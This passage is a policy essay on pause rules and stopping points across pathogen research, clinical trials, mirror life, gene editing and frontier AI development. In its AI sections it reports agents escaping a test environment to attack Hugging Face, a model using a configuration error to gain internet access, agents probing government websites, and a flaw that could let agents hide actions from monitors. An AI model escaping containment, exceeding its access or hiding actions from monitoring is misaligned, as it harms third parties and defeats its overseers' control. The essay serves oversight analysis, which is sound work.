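Most warnings in this field have concerned a whole class of experiments. The 2026 policy also requires something like a warning about each project. Under its definition, an experiment "has the potential" for an outcome if people with relevant expertise "would expect this outcome to occur with a non-trivial likelihood". They don't need to be confident that it will happen, but the definition excludes experiments for which they would call the outcome technically possible yet highly unlikely.

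This definition helps decide which universities need a review committee and when a scientist has to stop and reassess a project. The ban itself depends on the phrase "substantial risk", and the second category depends on "could potentially result in". The policy doesn't define either phrase, so scientists will probably use the one definition they have, although "substantial" ought to mean more than "non-trivial".

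None of these phrases has a number attached. Suppose a virologist thinks an experiment has a 1 percent chance of giving a deadly flu virus the ability to spread between people. Some experts would call that chance non-trivial and others would call it highly unlikely, and both would be using the words correctly. Most signers of the 2014 warning would want the experiment stopped. The definition's likelihood requirement also applies only to the laboratory result. The research need only be something that "could" cause harm. The definition may therefore cover an experiment whose likely result has only a remote chance of causing harm, but leave out one whose result is unlikely but would be catastrophic.

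The policy also does not specify how many experts must hold the expectation, or what happens when they disagree. In practice, the first expert to judge is the scientist proposing the experiment, who must state in writing whether it falls into either category. The next is the university's committee, which needs at least five members with relevant knowledge and no conflict of interest. That will be hard to arrange in a small department where everybody works together.

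The scientist's judgement matters most once an experiment is under way. Scientists with federal money for life sciences research have to keep checking their work against the definitions. If the work may have crossed into the banned category, the scientist must stop immediately and notify the university's designated contact, its committee and the funding agency within 24 hours. If it may belong in the second category, the scientist must stop, analyse the risks and inform the agency, with no fixed deadline. In both cases, one scientist's suspicion is enough to stop the work, but only on that scientist's own project.

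The duty to halt improves on the 2014 pause because it applies to whatever an experiment produces. A rule that covers only the results scientists anticipate does not help when an experiment goes in an unexpected direction, as NIH said happened in Wuhan. The duty also stops one project instead of a whole field, so a false alarm disrupts much less research.

Its weakness is that scientists who report a surprising result halt their own laboratory's work, which gives them a strong reason to keep quiet. The penalties are meant to outweigh that incentive. An agency can cut off current funding and bar the scientist or the institution from federal life sciences money for up to five years, which would end most careers in the field. It can also treat a researcher's violation as the employer's. Funding agreements will also make compliance "material" to payment under the False Claims Act, which lets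 the government recover three times its losses from a false claim.

The harshest provision lets agencies impose these penalties for failing to recognise dangerous research, as well as for hiding it. Experts disagree about what counts as dangerous, so an honest scientist could lose five years of funding over a judgement that many colleagues would have shared. A cautious university lawyer will advise reporting anything doubtful. If most researchers follow that advice, the review body will receive many harmless projects, as happened with the tuberculosis studies in 2025, and the few dangerous ones will be harder to find.

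### What the ban leaves out

The ban does not cover research done entirely on computers, including using software to design new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a country or institution of concern. The rules apply once someone proposes to build the design in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the government chose to have a group of officials from several agencies monitor the combination of biology and AI, rather than ban its use in hazardous projects.

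There is a good reason to exempt modelling, since a computer file cannot infect anybody and a ban would restrict a great deal of useful biology. But the exemption looks inconsistent, because the policy elsewhere treats dangerous information as a possible harm. A design for a dangerous virus is information of this kind, and someone other than its author could use it to build the virus.

The larger gap is in the rules for privately funded research. The United States has no general law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service. The main exception is a programme that controls who may possess, use and transfer certain listed agents and toxins. A company with no federal funding could design a new pathogen on a computer and make it in its own laboratory without breaking the 2026 policy. If the organism were not on the list, the company might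 not break any rule on pathogens. The government "strongly" encourages such companies to adopt equivalent checks and warns that failing to do so may affect their chances of federal money later, but that gives companies that don't want federal money little reason to comply.

Universities that take federal money have to look for dangerous work that other sponsors pay for and report it to their main funding agency every year. The policy gives the government no power to stop this work.

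A footnote in the policy acknowledges the gap and says that further legislation would be needed to stop all such research. The 2025 order had called for a strategy on privately funded work within 180 days, by the beginning of November 2025. In July 2026 the government was still promising that a working group would explore the options.

### Too loose and too strict

Scientists have criticised the new policy as both too loose and too strict. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a digest of a report in *Science*, quotes Lipsitch, now at Stanford, as saying that the ways of carrying out the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Lipsitch has wanted tighter control of this research for more than a decade, so he is not defending the experiments. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, suspects that the policy is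 meant "to put a chill on" every kind of infectious-disease research.

The American Society for Microbiology expects the broad categories to weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should spend money on safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting the work. Scientists for Science took the same position in 2014. Better facilities would make accidents rarer, but the 2014 accidents happened in some of the country's best-equipped laboratories.

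The government's main argument is that earlier rules were too easy to avoid. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), a fact sheet on the original order, says researchers used "subjective interpretation" to escape oversight, and presents enforcement and reporting as the solution. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* emphasises independent higher-level reviews and safeguards abroad. Officials also point out that the policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products.

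The government is right that the old system deserved to be replaced, because the funding agency chose what the reviewers saw and showed them almost nothing. But the new rules rely on interpretation at least as much as the old ones did. A tuberculosis researcher who reads them still cannot tell whether a study of drug resistance is banned, needs a review or falls outside the rules. The answer depends on whether resistance in one laboratory strain "could" cause significant harm, and experts who agree on the biology can disagree about that.

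Lipsitch's complaint therefore seems the fairest of these. Under the same text, a lenient review body could approve nearly everything, while a strict one could stop much of microbiology. A few dozen worked examples, each giving a real project, its category and the reason for it, would narrow that range. They would also give scientists some protection against punishment for an honest mistake, because a researcher could show that the project resembled one the government had allowed.

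The guidance that agencies owe to universities is the natural place for such examples. The agencies had until 17 November 2026 to issue it, and until 18 October to set up the review body. Another passage gives the heads of departments until 16 January 2027 to issue their own guidance. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the end of the 2025 suspension depends on both the guidance and the review body. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still listed the affected projects as paused. It is unclear whether the agencies met the autumn deadlines. Even if they did, a laboratory that lost its tuberculosis funding in July 2025 will have waited 16 months before anyone could begin the review, which may take another three.

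## Stopping points agreed before anyone raises an alarm

The American pathogen policy of 2026 leaves its hardest decisions until a project is under way. Someone then has to judge whether a result is worrying, and everyone involved knows whose work will stop if it is. Some designers of pause rules try to settle this earlier. They have researchers agree in advance to stop if they see a specific result, such as a certain number of deaths or a finished component of a cell, rather than promise to stop when experts warn.

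People can agree on a stopping rule more easily before they know whom it will hurt. A laboratory that stands to lose from a pause may later dispute whether the observation that triggers it happened, but will struggle to argue that the observation doesn't matter. The rule also means that no colleague has to be the one who raised the alarm. However, it covers only the dangers people thought of when they wrote it.

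### The boundary in a clinical trial

Medicine has the most experience with such rules. In a large drug trial, chance decides which patients get the drug and which get a placebo, and their doctors usually don't know who got which. But a small independent committee, often called a data monitoring board, reviews the results several times during the trial and can recommend stopping early if the drug is clearly harmful or clearly helpful.

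The board needs a rule because checking the data repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. By the usual standard, a difference between the groups counts as real if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 percent of the time. If a drug does nothing and the board applies this standard at five separate checks, it has about a 14 percent chance of stopping the trial because of a chance difference. In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a stopping threshold that is very strict at first and relaxes as evidence accumulates, which keeps the chance of a false alarm over the whole trial at 5 percent.

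Suppose the planners expect 400 deaths in two groups of equal size, and the board reviews the results after every 80. If the drug has no effect, each death is equally likely to occur in either group, and after *n* deaths the gap between the groups will typically be about √*n*. At review number *k* of five, the stopping boundary is 2.04 × √(5/*k*) times that typical gap. This is 4.56 × 8.94 after 80 deaths and 2.04 × 20 after 400, or 40.8 deaths in both cases. The boundary is the same at every review, so the board can set a single number before the first patient enrols. The gap is always even because each review comes at an even total, so the trial stops when one group has at least 42 more deaths than the other.

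| Deaths so far | Smallest split that stops the trial | Chance of a gap this large at this look if the drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 61 to 19 | under 0.001% |
| 160 | 101 to 59 | 0.1% |
| 240 | 141 to 99 | 0.8% |
| 320 | 181 to 139 | 2% |
| 400 | 221 to 179 | 4% |

Data of this kind can overturn what most experts believe. In the 1980s doctors commonly gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, assuming this would save lives. A poll of heart specialists in 1988 would probably have favoured the drugs. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute tested three of them in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, and stopped two in April 1989 after the trial's monitoring board saw the interim results. By the final count, 63 of the 755 patients on those two drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, a gap almost four times what chance would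 typically produce.

Boards treat the boundary as strong advice, so crossing it does not automatically stop a trial. They can also stop a trial because of a side effect that nobody listed beforehand, which partly makes up for the inability of any preset rule to cover unforeseen harms.

This method works in clinical trials because every patient adds data, the board counts the harm it wants to prevent, and one sponsor can tell every hospital to stop. Research on dangerous pathogens lacks all three conditions. At the accident rate that Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used for flu experiments, ten laboratories would have about one infection every 50 years. If one of those infections started a pandemic, that pandemic would be the first useful data point. No single body could have halted all such laboratories around the world.

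### Five lines on the way to mirror life

When there is no harm to count, researchers can still set stopping points between the steps of their work. Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025) propose this for mirror life in *Building Decision Points Into Research’s Slipperiest Slopes*. The five, two synthetic biologists and three scholars of philosophy and ethics, had been discussing mirror molecules for about five years. They agree with the 2024 warning that nobody should make mirror bacteria, but object that it did not specify which precursor research should go on. Precursor research is work that is harmless or useful in itself but brings the dangerous result closer. Readers could take the warning to allow everything up to the last easy step, or to forbid anything that might someday help make mirror bacteria, which in the extreme would include all of biochemistry.

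They picture research as a slope with ordinary biochemistry at the top and the release of a mirror bacterium at the bottom. They would place barriers at certain points on the slope, where work would stop while scientists and the public reconsider the risks and benefits. Society might then keep a barrier where it is or move it further down.

A good barrier should be clear enough that anyone can tell when a researcher has crossed it, and it should mark a difference that people care about. The National Academies once suggested allowing gene editing only for "serious" diseases, but that limit is unclear because people disagree about whether deafness or extreme shortness is serious. A limit on mixing human cells into animal embryos based on the animal's intelligence would fail the second requirement, because nothing morally important changes between a rat and a slightly more intelligent animal.

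Their model of a good barrier is the line between editing the cells of a living patient and editing an embryo, sperm or egg, which would pass the change on to descendants. They say this line has held for 50 years. That is a slight overstatement, because in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from edited embryos. But the violation was immediately obvious to everyone, whereas a vaguer rule would have left more room for excuses. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

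For mirror life, Evans and colleagues offer five candidates. The first two concern the ribosome, the molecular machine that builds proteins in every cell.

| Work stops before anyone makes | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary ribosome from scratch | Chemists would probably have to learn this before making a mirror version | It would sacrifice useful research on normal proteins |
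| A mirror ribosome | A crossing is unmistakable, and a mirror cell could not live without one | It would give up a way of making longer-lasting drugs |
| A wall or membrane around mirror machinery | Without an enclosure there is no cell | It is so near the bottom that people who had invested in the work might push on |
| A mirror cell that can reproduce | The danger comes from growth, and people readily understand that | Few scientists would want to make a cell that they could never let multiply |
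| A mirror cell that can reproduce outside the laboratory | It blocks the final step before the feared harm | The cell would already exist, and only its built-in limits would hold it back |

They do not formally choose, but they suggest that the mirror ribosome could be the prohibited step for now. It is probably the best of the five candidates. The 38 scientists behind the 2024 warning had already rejected reliance on crippled cells, which rules out the fifth candidate and weakens the case for the fourth.

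However, the mirror ribosome is much stronger as a clear line than as a moral one. Most people have a view about creating a living thing that can multiply, but few have one about a machine for making proteins. The stopping points that mean most to the public are close to the danger, while those at a safe distance look like technicalities. A line that looks technical may be harder to defend when a company wants to cross it to make a valuable drug.

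It also may not be safe for researchers to make mirror versions of all the other parts, even if nobody makes the ribosome, because anyone who later completed it would have much less left to do. One laboratory has already made parts of a mirror ribosome. The stopping point therefore needs to be clear, and permitted work needs to stay some distance short of it. Researchers should reassess that distance whenever they make progress on the other parts.

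Two of the five, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, work on the kind of molecules that a stricter line might rule out. That is a reason to want people without a laboratory at stake to help choose the line, though it doesn't undermine the argument, which anyone can check. Evans and colleagues want that too. They would ask the public at each barrier, because they think scientists and ethicists often guess at what the public values.

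### When stages produce a warning and when they don't

An earlier proposal for gene drive research included stopping points between stages. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that copies itself from one chromosome to the matching one, so that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit it instead of the usual half. Scientists hope to use gene drives to suppress the mosquitoes that carry malaria. In 2016 a committee of the National Academies proposed developing them in phases, from preparation and laboratory studies to field trials, staged release and monitoring afterwards. Researchers would reassess the project before each new phase and could stop at that point.

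Each phase of gene drive testing yields evidence about harm, unlike a barrier on the way to mirror life. Scientists can watch modified mosquitoes in a cage and learn whether the drive mutates or spreads to a related species before any insect goes outdoors.

The stopping points lose much of their value once the insects are outside. The simplest model assumes a gene drive that works perfectly and does not harm its carriers. If a share *q* of the relevant gene copies carry the drive in one generation, the share in the next is 1 − (1 − *q*)², so a drive that starts at 1 percent passes 99 percent in nine generations. Real drives are less efficient, and insects evolve resistance. Still, a few escaped insects could turn a field trial into a full release, so the most important decision comes before any insect leaves the laboratory.

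A step can serve as a stopping point only if its result arrives before the next step begins. In London in March 2006, doctors gave an experimental antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy volunteers about ten minutes apart. Within a day all six were critically ill. The trial had a sequence of increasing doses, but everybody in the first group had received the drug before anyone could see what it did. European regulators later advised leaving enough time between dosing the first volunteers to observe a reaction.

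For mirror life, the result might arrive too late whatever the schedule. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) reject governance that adapts as evidence comes in, because "there are few reliable early warning signs". Containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. So they want governments to act before any mirror organism exists, starting slow measures such as laws and treaties in parallel now. They also want the United States to commit never to make mirror life, even if it suspects another country of trying.

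The two proposals are compatible. A finished mirror ribosome would show how close chemists were to making a mirror cell, but not whether immune systems could cope with one, so RAND is right that it would not be a warning sign of harm. It could still be an agreed stopping point. A pause there would leave time for the immune experiments that researchers can do safely with mirror molecules, and if the results were bad, nobody would be one step away from making a mirror cell. The 2026 US policy, by contrast, withholds federal money only for creating the organisms, which leaves every earlier step open.

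### What AI companies promise to do

AI development falls somewhere between the drug trial and the mirror cell. A company can test a model repeatedly during training, as a monitoring board can with a trial's results. But the tests only measure what the model can do, so the company has to guess how much harm would follow.

Most leading developers have published safety policies built on if-then commitments, which are promises made in advance to take a stated safety step, such as pausing, if a stated danger sign appears. The sign is usually a capability threshold, a level of skill at some dangerous task. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists one element shared by company policies as a commitment to halt development if worrying capabilities emerge before the safeguards are ready.

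The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the model's risks. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target when given only a goal.

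OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards are needed. Management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The people who want to finish the model therefore also decide whether to delay it, subject to oversight by their own board. In a drug trial, by contrast, the board that sees the data has no stake in the drug.

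*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, examined how much such policies commit companies to do. It scored twelve companies' documents on 65 criteria, most adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied all the best practices in the group would have scored 54 percent.

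Four companies reached 50 percent on the promise to halt development, and the other eight got 25 percent or less. OpenAI committed to halting at Critical thresholds but did not address withdrawing a model already in use. Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models but used weaker language about release. Meta's promise applied only if a model could "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a second dangerous model might not count. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

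The danger signs were often just as vague. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less for putting numbers on them, and many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help to an attacker is meaningful. OpenAI was more exact about AI that speeds up AI research. One of its thresholds is an improvement as large as the step from its o1 model to o3, achieved in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less on how often they would test, whereas a clinical trial's monitoring board knows before the trial starts what date or number of deaths will prompt its next review.

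No company stated both the probability and the severity of the risk it would accept. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say how likely that harm could be before it would stop. Without that probability, people can disagree in good faith about whether the company has kept its promise, even when they see the same test result.

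A low score does not prove that a company will behave badly, because Stelling and colleagues graded documents rather than conduct. They also acknowledge that the scoring involves judgement. Young industries rarely have precise safety standards, and a threshold that looks exact may measure the wrong thing. Some of the policies have since changed. In February 2026, for instance, Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause.

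But the vagueness may be hard to fix, because the law has started to punish broken promises. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. A company now takes on much more legal risk by writing "we will stop if the model passes this test" than by writing "we may consider stopping." Unless regulators also set a minimum for what the promise must contain, the fines could encourage weaker promises.

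Competition gives companies another reason to keep their stopping points flexible. OpenAI and Anthropic both included clauses that let them judge their safeguards partly by what rivals were doing. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would add little risk if another developer had already released an equally dangerous one without protection. That can be true of any one company, but if they all reason this way, the least careful developer sets the standard for the rest.

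*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a 2025 report by Hastings-Woodhouse, suggests a stronger arrangement for a US government project to develop advanced AI. The project would set thresholds beyond which work must halt, and lower ones at which staff must report a capability, so that leaders would hear of a danger before it was time to stop. Engineers and leaders could also call an emergency pause for reasons nobody had listed in advance. At formal checkpoints, development would continue only if the project could make a positive case that it was safe. Most company promises lack the emergency pause, which turned out to matter in 2026.

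### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke out of their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents are AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, using tools such as a browser or a command line. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research settings where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which work could resume.

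Meanwhile, staff were testing Astra, an unreleased model that had not been involved in the attack. On the night of 6 August they concluded that they could not rule out that it had Critical cyber capabilities. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause in all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

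On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a wider stop in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by attempting tasks and receiving rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and *Path to Astra* (2026), also from OpenAI, reports that it restarted on 28 August. By 1 September, the company had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so, and that the new safeguards were good enough for release. Fortune (2026) reported on 8 September that the rollout had begun days earlier, about a month after the first warning.

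OpenAI gave both the attack on Hugging Face and the Astra results as reasons for slowing down, but only the Astra results triggered a rule that the company had written in advance. OpenAI applied that rule cautiously, acting when it could not rule out the danger instead of waiting for proof. No threshold gave warning of the attack. The agents involved ran on models that OpenAI had not rated Critical, so a serious incident happened below the level at which development was supposed to become dangerous.

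OpenAI's account helps explain the gap. The company believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, but its research environment did not have the same protection. Its monitoring concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. A capability threshold is of limited use if nobody is monitoring the model's behavior. OpenAI now says it needs an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework.

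The next pause also followed an incident. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. OpenAI's later statement *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. The public learned of it on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites that summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by AsiaOne, quotes the company as expecting to "hit pause" again. It also dates the earlier halt to July, which fits OpenAI's description of a stop soon after the Hugging Face attack.

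These pauses are evidence that a company will sometimes stop expensive work without a government order. They are weaker evidence for preset thresholds, since accidents prompted the stops in training. Outsiders also have to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of what stopped, for how long and why.

A smaller rule that OpenAI introduced in August looks more like a trial boundary. Automated monitors now watch training and evaluation in which its more capable models use tools. If a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Monitoring is constant, one organisation controls the work, and the default is to pause when the teams are unsure. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to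 run the monitored models.

Such a rule depends on reliable monitoring, and a capable model might conceal its conduct in a way that a drug cannot conceal the deaths it causes. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

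*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September during the pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, even if nobody has raised an alarm. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Work would wait until someone had argued convincingly that it was safe, whereas a threshold lets it continue until someone finds a danger sign. This gives more protection against dangers nobody foresaw, though the protection would depend heavily on who had to be convinced. OpenAI concedes that safety cases for AI are still an aspiration.

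### Europe's qualified alert

Nobody outside OpenAI had a formal power to set off its pauses. The European Union's AI Act gives outside experts a limited role of this kind through a "qualified alert". A scientific panel of up to 60 people with no financial ties to AI providers issues the alert. At least four-fifths of the panel must come from the EU and associated European countries. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) reports that the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026.

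The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the panel send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks) poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at Union level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The law presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The panel must give its reasons, describe the facts and identify a contact at the company.

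An alert also needs the votes of at least a simple majority of the members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), which reproduces the EU's detailed rules. With 60 members, that means 31. The vote can fail if most experts overlook a danger, but members need only "reason to suspect" it, which is a much lower bar than believing that harm is likely. A third of the members can also authorise a request for the Commission to demand information from a company, though the Commission's AI Office may refuse it.

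The alert goes to the AI Office. After informing a board of representatives from the member states, the Commission may, but does not have to, use its powers to assess the matter. It can demand documents, evaluate the model or have independent experts do so, and ask the company to reduce the risk. In the most serious cases, it can ask the company to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It may also designate the model as a systemic risk, which brings extra duties such as reporting serious incidents. A company that refuses to comply can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

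None of this happens automatically. The Act fixes the signal and the threshold in advance, but the Commission may decline to open an investigation after an alert. That discretion protects companies against a mistaken alert, but it also means that 31 worried experts cannot stop anything by themselves.

No alert appears to have become public, but the panel sends its alerts through a secure channel, so outsiders might not hear of one straight away. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, July 2025) reported that the Commission meant to rely on these alerts during the year before its full powers began in August 2026, but the panel had no members for the first ten months of that year.

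The Act has limited reach before release because it exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. The largest models are a partial exception. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold, which can happen before training ends, and an official code of practice asks its signatories to assess risks during development. But these duties concern models intended for the European market. When OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, the model was not yet on sale. If the panel had sent an alert that day, the Commission could have started asking questions, but OpenAI could have replied that the exemption covered its training runs.

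## Keeping rivals to a pause

When OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, its competitors had no obligation to stop too. A laboratory that pauses alone loses time, and it may gain little safety if others continue the same work. This problem mostly did not arise during the gene-splicing pause of 1974 because few people could do the experiments, most American laboratories depended on the same funder, and everybody expected to resume work within months.

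### Two laboratories

Suppose laboratories A and B must each choose whether to pause or continue. The table shows both laboratories' scores for each outcome, with A's first. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both laboratories would rather pause together than race, since each scores 3 if both pause and 1 if both continue. But if B pauses, A scores 4 by continuing and only 3 by pausing. If B continues, A scores 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and B is in the same position, so both continue and score 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because each laboratory gains by breaking its promise even when it is certain the other will keep its own.

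The result changes if each laboratory would rather pause whenever the other does. Perhaps its leaders fear an accident more than they want the lead, so that continuing alone is worth only 2 to them.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A continues** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now neither laboratory wants to break a pause that the other is keeping. They can still end up racing, because a laboratory that expects its rival to continue will continue too. This is an assurance game, in which the players lack only confidence in each other. If A thinks B will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 3*p* to A on average and continuing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so A should pause if *p* is above one half.

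A pause is harder to keep with more rivals. Suppose A has four, and the pause fails if any one of them continues. If A thinks each is 80 percent likely to keep its word, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is 0.8^4, or 41 percent. That is too low for A to pause, so it will continue. A would pause only if it thought each rival was at least about 84 percent likely to keep its word.

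A penalty can help even in the prisoner's dilemma, where continuing always gains a laboratory one point. If inspectors catch a share *d* of violators and the fine is *F* points, pausing is the better choice when *dF* is greater than 1. A fine of 2 works if inspectors catch more than half of violators, and a fine of 10 works if they catch more than a tenth. A laboratory facing such a fine should pause whatever it expects its rivals to do, which is the main advantage of a law over a pledge.

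Outsiders can't easily tell whether AI companies are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Fountain (2026), in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, describes their position as one where nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. That position fits an assurance game, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also claim it in public, because its best result is for rivals to stop while it continues. The sacrifices a company makes and the inspectors it lets in are better evidence than its statements.

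### Gene-edited babies

Biologists have tried for more than a decade to keep one another from heritable gene editing, the editing of embryos, eggs or sperm. By 2015, the CRISPR technique had made editing cheap and fairly precise. In *Science* that March, a group including David Baltimore and Paul Berg, two of the 1974 signatories, urged scientists not to attempt clinical use for the time being. Another group, writing in *Nature*, asked scientists not to edit human reproductive cells even in the laboratory. In December, an international summit in Washington concluded that making edited babies would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society.

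These were appeals, backed only by national laws. In November 2018 He Jiankui, of the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them immune to HIV. The announcement came on the eve of a second summit, in Hong Kong.

The organisers called the claim "deeply disturbing", according to an NPR report carried by KQED, but refused to back a moratorium. Baltimore, who chaired the summit, said that "draconian bans would be antithetical to the goals of science". The organisers thought the field had advanced enough to start defining a responsible path towards clinical trials. Alta Charo, a bioethicist who helped organise the meeting, argued that the failure was He's and not the scientific community's. Feng Zhang of MIT, one of the developers of CRISPR, had called for a moratorium as the summit opened, but accepted the outcome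 afterwards. More than 100 activists, bioethicists and scientists had asked for governments and the United Nations to impose a moratorium.

He had defended the experiment partly by citing a 2017 report from the US National Academies, which said that trials "might be permitted" for compelling medical reasons if there were no reasonable alternatives. The Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group in California, accused the summit's organisers of complicity for letting such language stand as permission to proceed. That is too harsh, since the report also required research showing that editing was safe. But the episode showed that a scientist who wants to go ahead can decide that the conditions have been met, unless somebody else has the job of deciding.

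In March 2019 Zhang, Berg and 16 others called in *Nature* for a moratorium after all. They wanted each country to pledge to allow no heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it first gave public notice, discussed the plan internationally and found broad agreement at home. They did not propose a treaty, and most governments never made the pledge. That December a Chinese court sent He Jiankui to prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000 at the time.

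In May 2025, three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable human genome editing. They had a commercial reason to want a moratorium, because their members treat living patients and a scandal over an edited baby could damage them badly. Meanwhile, start-ups in the United States were raising money to study embryo editing.

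Scientists in this field have mostly shown restraint, although He's experiment produced a third child in 2019. The rewards for breaking ranks are small. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can have embryos tested and choose an unaffected one, and since late 2015 Congress has barred the US drug regulator from considering a trial of edited embryos. A scientist who goes ahead alone can expect notoriety and possibly prison. An AI company that broke a pause would have more to gain, because it could expect to attract customers and investors. However, the case gives little hope of detecting violations early. A few American scientists knew about He's plans in advance and raised no public alarm, and the world heard of the experiment only after the twins were born.

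### From the 2023 letter to Anthropic's retreat

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter called for a public and verifiable pause that included every important developer, and for a government moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, but the leading laboratories did not pause and no government imposed a moratorium. The letter included no method for verifying a pause and gave no company a reason to stop before its rivals did.

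Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks the proposal made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling stronger ones, so slowing down to study them would have been "like trying to study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria". This is a good argument about laboratory research, but it doesn't address diplomacy. Governments and companies could have used those six months to work out how to verify a later pause, which they still didn't know how to do in 2026.

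In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026, reasoning that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping alone would not help anyone. Time also reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

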